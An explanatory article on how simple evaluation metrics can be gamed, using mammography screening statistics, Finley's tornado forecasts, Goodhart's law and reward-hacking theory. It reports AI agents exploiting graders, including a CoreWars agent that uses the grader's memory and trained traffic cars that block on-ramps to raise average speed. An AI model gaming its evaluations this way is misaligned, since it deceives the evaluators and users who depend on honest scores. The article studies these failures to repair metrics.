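# Loopholes in simple evaluation metrics for AI outputs, and how safety measures are revised against them

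## What an evaluation metric counts

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns a system's outputs on a test set into a number meant to show how good the system is. AI developers use these numbers to choose between versions of a system, researchers to rank methods, and buyers such as hospitals to decide whether a product is worth installing. The number usually stands in for something harder to observe. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2022), a set of recommendations on testing image-analysis software, describes metrics as proxies for what matters in the field and contrasts them with the direct measures doctors use for new treatments, such as survival and complication rates.

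A metric is a proxy for the quality it is meant to measure, and some simple metrics give high scores to systems that do nothing useful. Researchers have revised a number of these metrics after noticing the problem. Medical imaging illustrates it well because the outputs are often simple (a flag or no flag) and the consequences of each kind of mistake are fairly concrete. The same problem occurs in tests of language models and of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multistep tasks with software tools.

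### A screening example

Suppose a system reads 10,000 screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays of women without symptoms. Sixty of the women have cancer. The system flags 48 of those 60 for further examination, along with 497 women who do not have cancer. Each woman falls into one of the four cells of a two-by-two table, also called a confusion matrix.

| | Cancer present | Cancer absent | Total |
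|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 48 (hits) | 497 (false alarms) | 545 |
| **Not flagged** | 12 (misses) | 9,443 (correctly unflagged) | 9,455 |
| **Total** | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Five common numbers come straight out of these counts.

| Number | Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 60 / 10,000 | 0.6% | How common is cancer among the women screened? |
| Accuracy | (48 + 9,443) / 10,000 | 94.9% | How often is the system right? |
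| Sensitivity | 48 / 60 | 80% | What share of the women with cancer does the system flag? |
| Specificity | 9,443 / 9,940 | 95% | What share of the women without cancer does the system leave unflagged? |
| Precision | 48 / 545 | 8.8% | What share of the flagged women have cancer? |

Computer scientists often call sensitivity "recall", and doctors often call precision "positive predictive value". In breast screening, however, the "recall rate" is the share of women whom the clinic calls back, here 545 of 10,000, or about 5.5%.

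Different people need different rows of that table. Sensitivity matters most to a woman with a tumour, and specificity to a woman without one. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German screening programme, links higher sensitivity to fewer cancers surfacing between screening rounds, and higher specificity to less anxiety and fewer unnecessary invasive procedures. Precision matters to a woman who has just been called back and wants to know how worried to be, and to the clinic, which has to examine about eleven women for each cancer it finds. Accuracy is much less useful to any of them. The 94.9% figure almost entirely reflects results for women without cancer, who account for 9,443 of the system's 9,491 correct answers.

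Screening programmes mostly track numbers close to their daily work. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening*, a systematic review, covers eleven breast-screening guidelines. All of them recommend monitoring the recall rate, ten recommend monitoring the number of cancers found per 1,000 women (4.8 in the example), and seven recommend monitoring precision.

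The gap between 95% specificity and 8.8% precision surprises many people. It comes from prevalence. Five per cent of 9,940 women is a far larger group than 80% of 60 women, so false alarms outnumber hits by ten to one. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If half of the 10,000 women had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 4,000 hits and 250 false alarms, and precision would be 94%. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) point out in *ESR Essentials*, in guidance for European radiologists, that studies for regulatory approval commonly use test sets like this, in which about half the patients have the disease. Their example is an approved tool that looks for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs. It has 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but at a hospital where 3% of patients have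 such clots, 63% of its flags are false alarms.

The invented mammography figures are fairly close to real ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from MASAI, a randomised trial that compared radiologists who had AI support with the usual two radiologists who did not. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives the sensitivity as 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and the specificity as 98.5% in both groups. In the example, this higher specificity would cut the false alarms from 497 to about 149 and raise precision to roughly 24%.

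### The threshold

Most systems of this kind give each image a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag the image if its score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. An image with a score of 0.6 is flagged if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, so the counts in the two-by-two table depend on the threshold as well as the trained model.

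Choosing the threshold is difficult. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system in British screening services. Part of the study used current patients, though the system's decisions did not affect their care. For this part, the team first set the threshold using older images. At one service the system would have called back 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team changed the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10% respectively.

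A threshold can also matter more than the choice of model. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, trained nine image classifiers to recognise pneumonia in a public collection of children's chest X-rays and scored each by the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Replacing the default threshold of 0.5 with one chosen on a separate set of images changed the score by a mean of 0.090 across the models. The best and worst of the eight classifiers that started from pretrained networks differed by only 0.060.

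### The reference standard

To fill in the columns of the two-by-two table, evaluators need to know which women have cancer. In practice they rely on a reference standard, an answer they treat as correct, which may come from a biopsy, an expert's reading, or a period of follow-up. Each of these sources has its own errors.

Biopsy is the strongest of the three, but even there pathologists disagree. *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared 6,900 readings of breast biopsy slides by 115 practising pathologists with the consensus of a three-member expert panel. The pathologists matched the panel on 75.3% of readings. The panel's own members, working independently, were unanimous on 75% of cases. These figures probably overstate the doubt about an ordinary cancer diagnosis, since only 23 of the 240 cases were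 invasive cancers, where agreement was highest, and most of the rest were benign or borderline changes. Any doubt that remains still affects a metric that treats biopsy results as the correct answers.

Women whom nobody flagged usually don't have a biopsy, so evaluators wait to see who develops cancer. How long they wait changes the result. *Performance measures of 8,169,869 examinations in the National Breast Cancer Screening Program*, a study from Taiwan, counts a miss if doctors diagnose cancer within 12 months of a negative mammogram. Gommers and colleagues count "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round.

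In their study, Google's system flagged 91.3% of the 876 cancers that the original screening had found, but only about a quarter of the 336 that appeared between rounds and about a quarter of the 789 found at the next round. Its sensitivity over all 2,001 cancers was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader on the same women, so the low figure does not indicate a poor system. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible at the original screening, or may not yet have existed. Comparing the 54.1% with MASAI's 80.5% would mean comparing two reference standards as much as two ways of reading mammograms.

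Errors in the reference standard can be systematic. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess clinical AI, explains that if doctors have underdiagnosed a disease in some group of patients, a system that repeats their omissions will look accurate in that group, while one that finds the missed cases will look wrong. The reference standard can also include the system's own answers. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* is a study of commercial software that reads X-rays of dogs and cats. A published commentary objects that the study took as correct the majority opinion of a group that included the software.

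### Whole images, lesions and outlines

So far each woman has counted once. Maier-Hein and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether the software labels a whole image, an object in it, or individual pixels. A "hit" means something different in each type of task.

- **Judging a whole image.** The system answers yes or no for the scan or the patient, as in the mammography table.
- **Finding a lesion.** The system has to mark where the suspicious spot is. Evaluators need a rule for when a mark is close enough, and Klontzas and colleagues give typical cut-offs: the area shared by the system's box and the expert's box, divided by the total area that the two boxes cover, must exceed 0.1 or 0.5. There is no natural count of places that the system correctly left alone, so false alarms per image commonly take the place of specificity.
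- **Outlining it.** The system has to label every pixel as tumour or not, for example to measure a tumour's volume. Here the usual metric is the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the expert's outline to 1 for an identical one.

A system can do well at identifying which patients have cancer but fail to locate the cancer. Among interval cancers where Google's system had flagged the earlier mammogram, it marked the correct breast in 88.0% of cases and the precise lesion in 58.1%. A metric that counts whole patients counts all of these cases as correct, including those where a radiologist following the marks would have looked in the wrong place.

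The reference standard is also harder to establish for finer tasks. For *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (2011), a public collection of 1,018 chest scans, four experienced radiologists marked nodules independently and then reviewed their marks after seeing one another's. Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 millimetres or more, all four agreed on 928, or 34.7%. The number of hits a lesion finder scores on these scans therefore depends heavily on how many radiologists must agree before a nodule counts.

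### Loopholes and other ways to get a misleading score

A loophole is a way to score well on a metric without achieving the goal the metric stands for. Many loopholes involve degenerate behaviour, which ignores the input or does no work, such as always giving the same answer, never flagging, flagging everyone or refusing every request. Flagging all 10,000 women gives a sensitivity of 100%, and flagging none gives an accuracy of 99.4%, higher than that of the system in the table.

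The standard way to look for such a loophole is to run a trivial baseline, a deliberately useless system, through the test and see what it scores. In the pneumonia study, a classifier that answers "pneumonia" for every child gets 62.5% accuracy, because 62.5% of the test images show pneumonia. The equivalent for software agents is an agent that returns empty responses, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call a "trivial agent" in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports running such an agent on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs. It passed 5 of the 115 tasks, and those 5 required no change to the database and no reply. A genuine agent's score on those 5 tasks means little until evaluators remove or repair them.

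Not every wrong answer or inflated score involves a loophole. An ordinary error is a failure at the task itself and lowers the score, whereas a loophole raises it. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women whose cancers were found between screening rounds. In 82 of these cases, radiologists could see nothing abnormal even in hindsight. A system that doesn't flag one of those 82 has missed a cancer, so its sensitivity falls.

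Overfitting to a test set also raises the score, but by fitting the system to chance features of one sample. Vangala and colleagues overfitted deliberately to measure the effect. When they chose each threshold by looking at the test answers, the average of sensitivity and specificity rose by a further 0.083. Test data is leaked when test cases or their answers are used in training. Kelly and colleagues guarded against this by replacing any woman whose images had been used to train or test Google's system.

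Testing on new data usually distinguishes these problems. A score that came from overfitting or a leak should drop on unused images. A system that never flags anyone will still get about 99.4% accuracy on the next 10,000 women, as long as prevalence stays the same. The distinction is less clear for software agents, which can sometimes find the answers during the test. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) puts access to hidden answers in the same class as exploiting a weak grader, since in both cases the agent satisfies the checker while bypassing the intended task.

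None of this requires cheating. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes one case in which an agent exploited the grader and another in which it did not. In the first, an agent had to write a strong program for CoreWars, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. It worked out that the grader kept a program's memory from one round to the next, and wrote a program that tried two stock strategies in the early rounds and then stuck with the better one. In the second, an agent had to summarise a book chapter. It read the file and stopped without writing anything, but received full marks solely because of a fault in the scoring.

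Training and tuning can likewise find a loophole without anyone looking for it. Suppose the mammography team picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. Raising the threshold might cut the hits from 48 to 30 and the false alarms from 497 to 170. The system would then miss 30 cancers instead of 12, but its accuracy would rise from 94.9% to 98.0%. An automatic search would keep that change and try a higher threshold next. Optimisation pressure is how hard training, tuning or competition pushes a system towards a higher score. The more of it there is, the more likely a loophole is to be used.

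## Why a goal is hard to state as a number

Developers can often repair a loophole once they know about it. But a general argument suggests that nearly every metric leaves some gap between the score and the goal, and that strong selection by score tends to find the gap. It has five steps:

1. The goal depends on things that the test does not record.
2. A metric can use only what the test records.
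3. Two systems can therefore get the same score while one is worth much more than the other.
4. Training, tuning and purchasing select systems by score.
5. Strong selection therefore tends to find behaviour that scores well and is worth little.

The first three steps are fairly safe to accept. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the problem as lossy compression, in which training reduces aims such as truthfulness and safety, which have many parts and depend on context, to a few numbers. The fifth step is more open to dispute, because even if a good system and a bad one get equal scores, the bad one won't necessarily be selected.

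### A ladder of goals in breast screening

Breast screening shows how much a test can leave out. Screening is meant to prevent deaths, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, puts the reduction in breast-cancer deaths from organised mammography at roughly 20–30%. A developer with an archive of old mammograms cannot measure that reduction and has to use a less direct measure.

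| Goal, from lowest to highest | What evaluators would have to know | When they can know it |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags the image | The system's output | At once |
| Doctors confirm a cancer | Biopsy results, and later diagnoses among women whom nobody called back | After weeks to a few years |
| The cancer would have caused harm | What would have happened without screening | Never, for an individual woman |
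| Screening averts a death | Death rates in comparable groups with and without screening | After many years, and only for groups |

Sensitivity, specificity and precision compare flags with confirmed cancers, so they reach no higher than the second row. But some confirmed cancers would never have caused harm. *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition*, a modelling study, defines overdiagnosis as the detection of a breast cancer that doctors would not have diagnosed during the woman's life without screening. This differs from a false alarm because the biopsy does show cancer, so the flag counts as a hit under the reference standard.

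Much of the concern is about ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. It makes up about a quarter of the breast cancers that doctors detect in countries with screening programmes. Only some cases ever become invasive. According to *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ*, a systematic review, surgery does not significantly improve survival. Doctors treat it anyway, because they can't reliably tell which cases are dangerous.

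That also means nobody can identify which women screening overdiagnosed, so researchers have to infer the number from whole populations. *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening*, a Norwegian study, assumed that without screening the cancer rate would have stayed at its 1980–1985 level, and attributed a fixed share of the cancers found at screening to overdiagnosis. Estimates vary with such assumptions, and published ones range from about 10% to more than 50% for breast cancer as a whole, and from 20% to 91% for carcinoma in situ.

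Timing causes much of the disagreement. Screening finds cancers earlier, which raises the number diagnosed for a while even if all of them would have surfaced eventually. Ciatto (2009), in *The overdiagnosis nightmare*, raised this point against a Danish analysis that had put overdiagnosis as high as 33%, when the usual estimate was 5–10%. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* reports that overdiagnosis is more likely in older women, but that short follow-up hides the difference.

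Overdiagnosis raises sensitivity without helping anyone. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the system found 48 of 60 cancers. Suppose the developers update it, and it now finds ten more cancers, all of them harmless. Those ten were not among the 60, because nobody would otherwise have diagnosed them. They add ten to both the hits and the known cancers, so sensitivity rises from 80% to 58/70, or 82.9%. If the false alarms stay at 497, precision rises too, from 8.8% to 10.5%. The system still misses the same 12 cancers, and ten women get treatment they didn't need. Harmless cancers that the system misses are never counted, so finding them can only raise sensitivity.

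### The MASAI trial

The number of interval cancers is one measure that is closer to the goal. These cancers surface without the help of screening, so they are not overdiagnosed, and a system cannot reduce their number by finding harmless cancers.

The main outcome of MASAI, the randomised trial whose sensitivity figures were given earlier, was interval cancers. The trial enrolled 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist, rather than the usual two, read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings.

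| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the reading workload fell by 44%. Finding the extra cancers did not require calling back many more women. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without among the first 80,033 participants.

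The result for interval cancers is less clear. Gommers and colleagues report a ratio of 0.88 between the two rates, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. They set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. They succeeded, since the upper end of the interval is an 18% increase, but the data are also compatible with no reduction.

The AI group's sensitivity is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, compared with about 74% without AI. If its interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement would have appeared even if the AI had prevented no interval cancers. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* (53,043 and 52,872 women), these rates imply about 75 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining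 64 or so extra detections could be dangerous cancers caught one or more screening rounds early, or they could be overdiagnosed.

The expert panel leans towards a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for carcinoma in situ, which is reassuring because carcinoma in situ is thought to account for most overdiagnosis. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a harmless invasive cancer would probably also be small and confined to the breast. Only longer follow-up can distinguish a real benefit from overdiagnosis.

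In a Norwegian comparison of two versions of one commercial AI model, whether the newer version looked better depended on which cancers were counted. It gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% for the new version and 45.0% for the old.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, uses a main outcome closer to deaths averted, though still not the same thing. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how the trial randomly offered an MRI scan to some women whose mammograms had been judged clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. The outcome is advanced cancer over 27 months, meaning an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres, or a cancer in the lymph nodes.

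### Whether selection finds the gap

So a score can rise without the goal improving. The remaining question is whether selection by score makes this likely.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a version of the claim by adapting a 1991 result from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers with several duties shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure. Wang and Huang assume that quality has several parts, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the AI agent has limited resources and responds to the evaluation. Under these assumptions, the agent puts too little effort into the parts that the evaluation omits.

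The size of the loss depends on the details. Suppose a team has 100 units of effort to divide between finding cancers, which the test measures, and telling dangerous cancers from harmless ones, which it doesn't. The two are equally valuable, each improves with the square root of the effort put into it, and the team gives equal weight to the score and the real goal. The best split is 50–50, but under Wang and Huang's formula the team puts 80 units into finding cancers and 20 into telling them apart. The total value falls from 14.1 to 13.4, or about 5%. The proof shows only that the result is worse than the best use of the same effort, so the result can still be valuable. The model also assumes that work on one quality never improves another. In practice, a network that gets better at finding cancers may well get better at grading them too.

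There are three main objections to the stronger conclusion.

Selection by score is often weak. A hospital that picks the best of three products is hardly searching for loopholes, so the score will probably serve it well. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, has studied why benchmarks have driven progress despite their flaws. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this objection mathematically. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an underspecified proxy causes a catastrophe, but an agent whose capabilities are limited enough can use such a proxy to do better than the status quo.

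This objection is correct, and it limits the argument to strong selection. But it's hard to know beforehand where weak selection ends. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which the score and the true goal rose together for a while, until the goal suddenly collapsed while the score kept rising.

A bad behaviour that would score well does no harm if no system can produce it. Software that only assigns a number to each mammogram cannot tamper with the biopsy results, and if harmless and dangerous cancers look identical on the image, it cannot favour the harmless ones. But it can still cause overdiagnosis without aiming to, because a general rise in sensitivity detects more cancers of both kinds. More capable systems can produce a wider range of behaviours, and an agent with access to files can sometimes cheat on the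 test itself. Wang and Huang point out that tools interact in pairs, with 45 pairs among 10 tools and 190 among 20, so the number of ways to go wrong can grow faster than evaluators add checks.

Honest developers can exploit a gap without meaning to, as the earlier example of an automatic threshold search showed. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reviews several formal studies and concludes that the gap widens with optimization pressure and is a property of the proxy, not a result of anyone's intent. Honesty helps once a developer has noticed the problem, but noticing it requires some independent check on quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests watching for a score that goes up while independently assessed quality goes down, but warns that this sign can be absent, for example when the exploit was there from the start.

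### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

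*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can fail when it is optimized. Only the last, called adversarial, requires a second party with different aims.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. A score reflects both quality and luck, so the highest scorer has usually been lucky. Suppose twenty mammography systems all have a true sensitivity of 80%, and a hospital tests each one on a different set of 60 cancers. Three times out of four, the best score will be 88% or higher, but the hospital that buys the top scorer still gets an 80% system. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to deal with, because a buyer can use Bayesian statistics to adjust an extreme score towards what is plausible.

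In *extremal* Goodhart, selecting for high values of a measure leads to cases where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Ordinary screening services that find more cancers per 1,000 women may also miss fewer dangerous ones. But a system tuned to maximize that number could do so largely by finding tiny, harmless cancers. *Embedded Agency* calls this variant especially scary because the change in behaviour can be sharp and come with little warning.

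*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the metric directly and breaks its link to the goal. Suppose experienced radiologists call back fewer women and also miss fewer cancers. A manager who sees the pattern might order every clinic to lower its recall rate. The order would not make any radiologist more experienced, and some might comply by not calling back women with doubtful results.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. If a hospital announces that it will buy the system with the highest sensitivity, a vendor can win the contract by lowering its system's threshold just before the test, which leaves the hospital with more false alarms.

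*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this classification's regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The first objection has some merit, because choosing the luckiest of several systems makes the score misleading without making the choice any worse.

Majka and El-Mhamdi ask when more optimisation stops improving the goal. They treat the score as the goal plus an error, and model optimisation as keeping only cases that score above a rising cut-off. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising with the cut-off. For example, if the two are independent and the goal has three times the error's variance, then at high cut-offs every four extra points of score correspond to about three points of real improvement. The correlation between score and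 goal among the remaining cases still shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart.

Heavy-tailed errors, where enormous errors are rare but not negligible, lead to worse results. A very high score is then more likely to reflect a huge error than outstanding quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already distinguished a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case by making large errors coincide with low values of the goal. Loopholes look a lot like these errors, since they are uncommon among ordinary systems, inflate the score greatly, and do little for the goal. It isn't clear how often real metrics behave this way, because evaluators can't observe the goal or the error directly. The score in these models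 can also grow without limit, whereas sensitivity can't exceed 100%.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues look for a much stronger guarantee. They ask when a proxy is "unhackable", meaning that no increase in the proxy can ever come with a decrease in the goal. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and J is the total reward that a policy can expect. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

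J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. Suppose the owner rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. As long as the robot follows a fixed plan, this proxy is unhackable, meaning that no plan earns more proxy reward than another while cleaning fewer rooms. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms.

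Even the better proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, earns an average of 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens to almost every proxy once all random policies are available. The reason is geometric. A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction, and policies further in that direction have higher expected reward. Allowing random policies makes the set of points solid, so a small step in any direction from a point inside it leads to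 another available policy.

Let u be the direction of the true reward and v the direction of the proxy, each with length 1. If they differ, a small step along v − u raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, each in proportion to 1 − u·v, where u·v is the cosine of the angle between them. Only two kinds of proxy avoid this. One has the same direction as the true reward and so ranks every policy the same way, but it is as hard to write down as the goal itself. The other gives every policy the same reward, so it has no direction and is useless. Considering only policies with high proxy rewards doesn't help, because that set also contains policies from which a small step in any direction stays within the set.

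A finite set of policies leaves more room for a proxy that never reverses the true reward's ranking, because the set consists of separate points. As the true reward's direction is slowly rotated, two policies must tie before they swap places, so a proxy that stops at the first tie loses a distinction without reversing one. With fixed cleaning plans, the owner's first proxy loses a distinction this way by tying cleaning the kitchen with doing nothing. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this part of the theory: the method fails if all the points lie on one line, because rotation then makes every policy tie at once.

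A hospital that compares four finished products at fixed thresholds chooses from a finite set, while training searches a set much closer to a continuous one. The proof covers metrics that add up over cases, such as accuracy, but it doesn't directly cover precision or the Dice score, which are ratios whose denominators depend on what the system does. Skalse and colleagues also stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Even if a damaging pair of policies exists, training may never move from the better policy to the worse one.

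### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Almost no realistic proxy is unhackable, so later work has tried a less strict definition. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only that the proxy correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as the way people already behave. Reward hacking then occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy did.

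One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to manage the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys, because in ordinary traffic a higher average speed means shorter journeys. When researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely, but drivers on the ramps were stuck.

Human drivers hardly ever do this, so it could not be seen from the correlation in ordinary traffic. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore added a penalty for straying from the situations and actions typical of the base policy. The table shows the median true reward in three simulations, where values closer to zero are better.

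| Simulation | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

Without the penalty, training produced much worse results than leaving the base policy unchanged. With it, traffic and glucose control came close to the best available result, but the pandemic simulation improved only slightly. These results use the best penalty strength for each task. The researchers could identify it because they knew the true reward, which a developer normally wouldn't.

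Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go a step further and train the system against the worst true reward that is consistent with the observed correlation. Their approach gives a lower limit on the real improvement:

gain in goal ≥ r × (gain in proxy) − √(1 − r²) × √(D − (gain in proxy)²)

Here r is the correlation, D measures how far the new behaviour differs from the base policy, and the gains are in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a D of 2, the goal must improve by at least 0.2. If D is 5, the goal could fall by 0.4 despite the same proxy gain. Across five test environments, the method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty.

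*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable when the only two policies compared are the optimised one and a reference policy. This proof does not settle whether repeated corrections could completely close the gap between the proxy and the goal.

All of this depends on the base policy covering the relevant behaviour. For behaviour the base policy never produces, the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward can be, and Liu and colleagues' formula does not apply. In mammography, the natural base policy is what radiologists do now. Evidence that screening saves lives comes from the kinds of cancer that radiologists have been calling women back for. That evidence supports an AI system that finds more of these cancers fairly well, but a system that starts flagging much fainter changes could raise its sensitivity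 by finding cancers that nobody yet knows are helpful to find.

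## Systems that never flag anything, and scores that correct for chance

In the spring of 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he judged from weather maps whether conditions in each district were favourable for tornadoes over the next 8 or 16 hours. That July he published results showing accuracy above 94% in every month. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the three months into one table.

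| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

Critics noticed the flaw within weeks. In August, a letter to *Science* signed only "G." remarked that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert made the same point under his own name in September. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that Gilbert was also "G.", though nobody has confirmed it. In a passage transcribed by Halbert (2021) in *Library Series*, Gilbert attributes the fallacy to treating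 a rare event and its absence as equally difficult to forecast.

Gilbert still thought the forecasts showed encouraging progress, and the table supports him. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of the 2,803 cases, so about 1.8 of 100 warnings issued at random would have been correct. Finley got 28 right, roughly 15 times as many. Accuracy therefore ranked a skilled forecaster below one who never warned of a tornado, a result now called the accuracy paradox.

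### When doing nothing wins

A system beats one that never flags anything on accuracy only if its hits outnumber its false alarms, which means its precision is above 50%. Both systems get credit for the cases that the flagging system correctly leaves alone. The flagging system also gets credit for its hits, while the one that never flags gets credit for every case where the other raises a false alarm.

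Finley's precision was 28%. The mammography system's was only 8.8%, which is why calling no one back, with an accuracy of 99.4%, beat it in the earlier example. Calling no one back would also be more accurate than a much better system. In the AI group of the MASAI trial, clinics called back about 22 women per 1,000 and found 6.4 cancers, a precision of about 29%.

Tuning a system for accuracy can also produce one that never flags anything. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, discuss a method of forecasting avalanches that finds the past days most similar to today and issues a warning if at least *k* of them had an avalanche. In a Swiss data set, no value of *k* gave a precision above 30%, so maximising accuracy would mean setting *k* so high that the method never issued a warning.

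Forecasters can also raise their accuracy by hedging. Ferro and Stephenson (2011) say in *Extremal Dependence Indices* that meteorologists have no agreed definition of hedging, but one sense they discuss is changing forecasts in a way that takes no skill and still improves the score. Suppose Finley had tossed a coin for each of his 100 warnings and withdrawn the warning on heads. On average, he would have lost 14 hits and avoided 36 false alarms, raising his accuracy from 96.6% to 97.4%.

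### The repairs of the 1880s

Gilbert's first repair was to ignore the correct negatives, which make up almost all of Finley's successes. He divided the hits by the number of cases in which a tornado was forecast, observed or both:

Gilbert's ratio = 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.23

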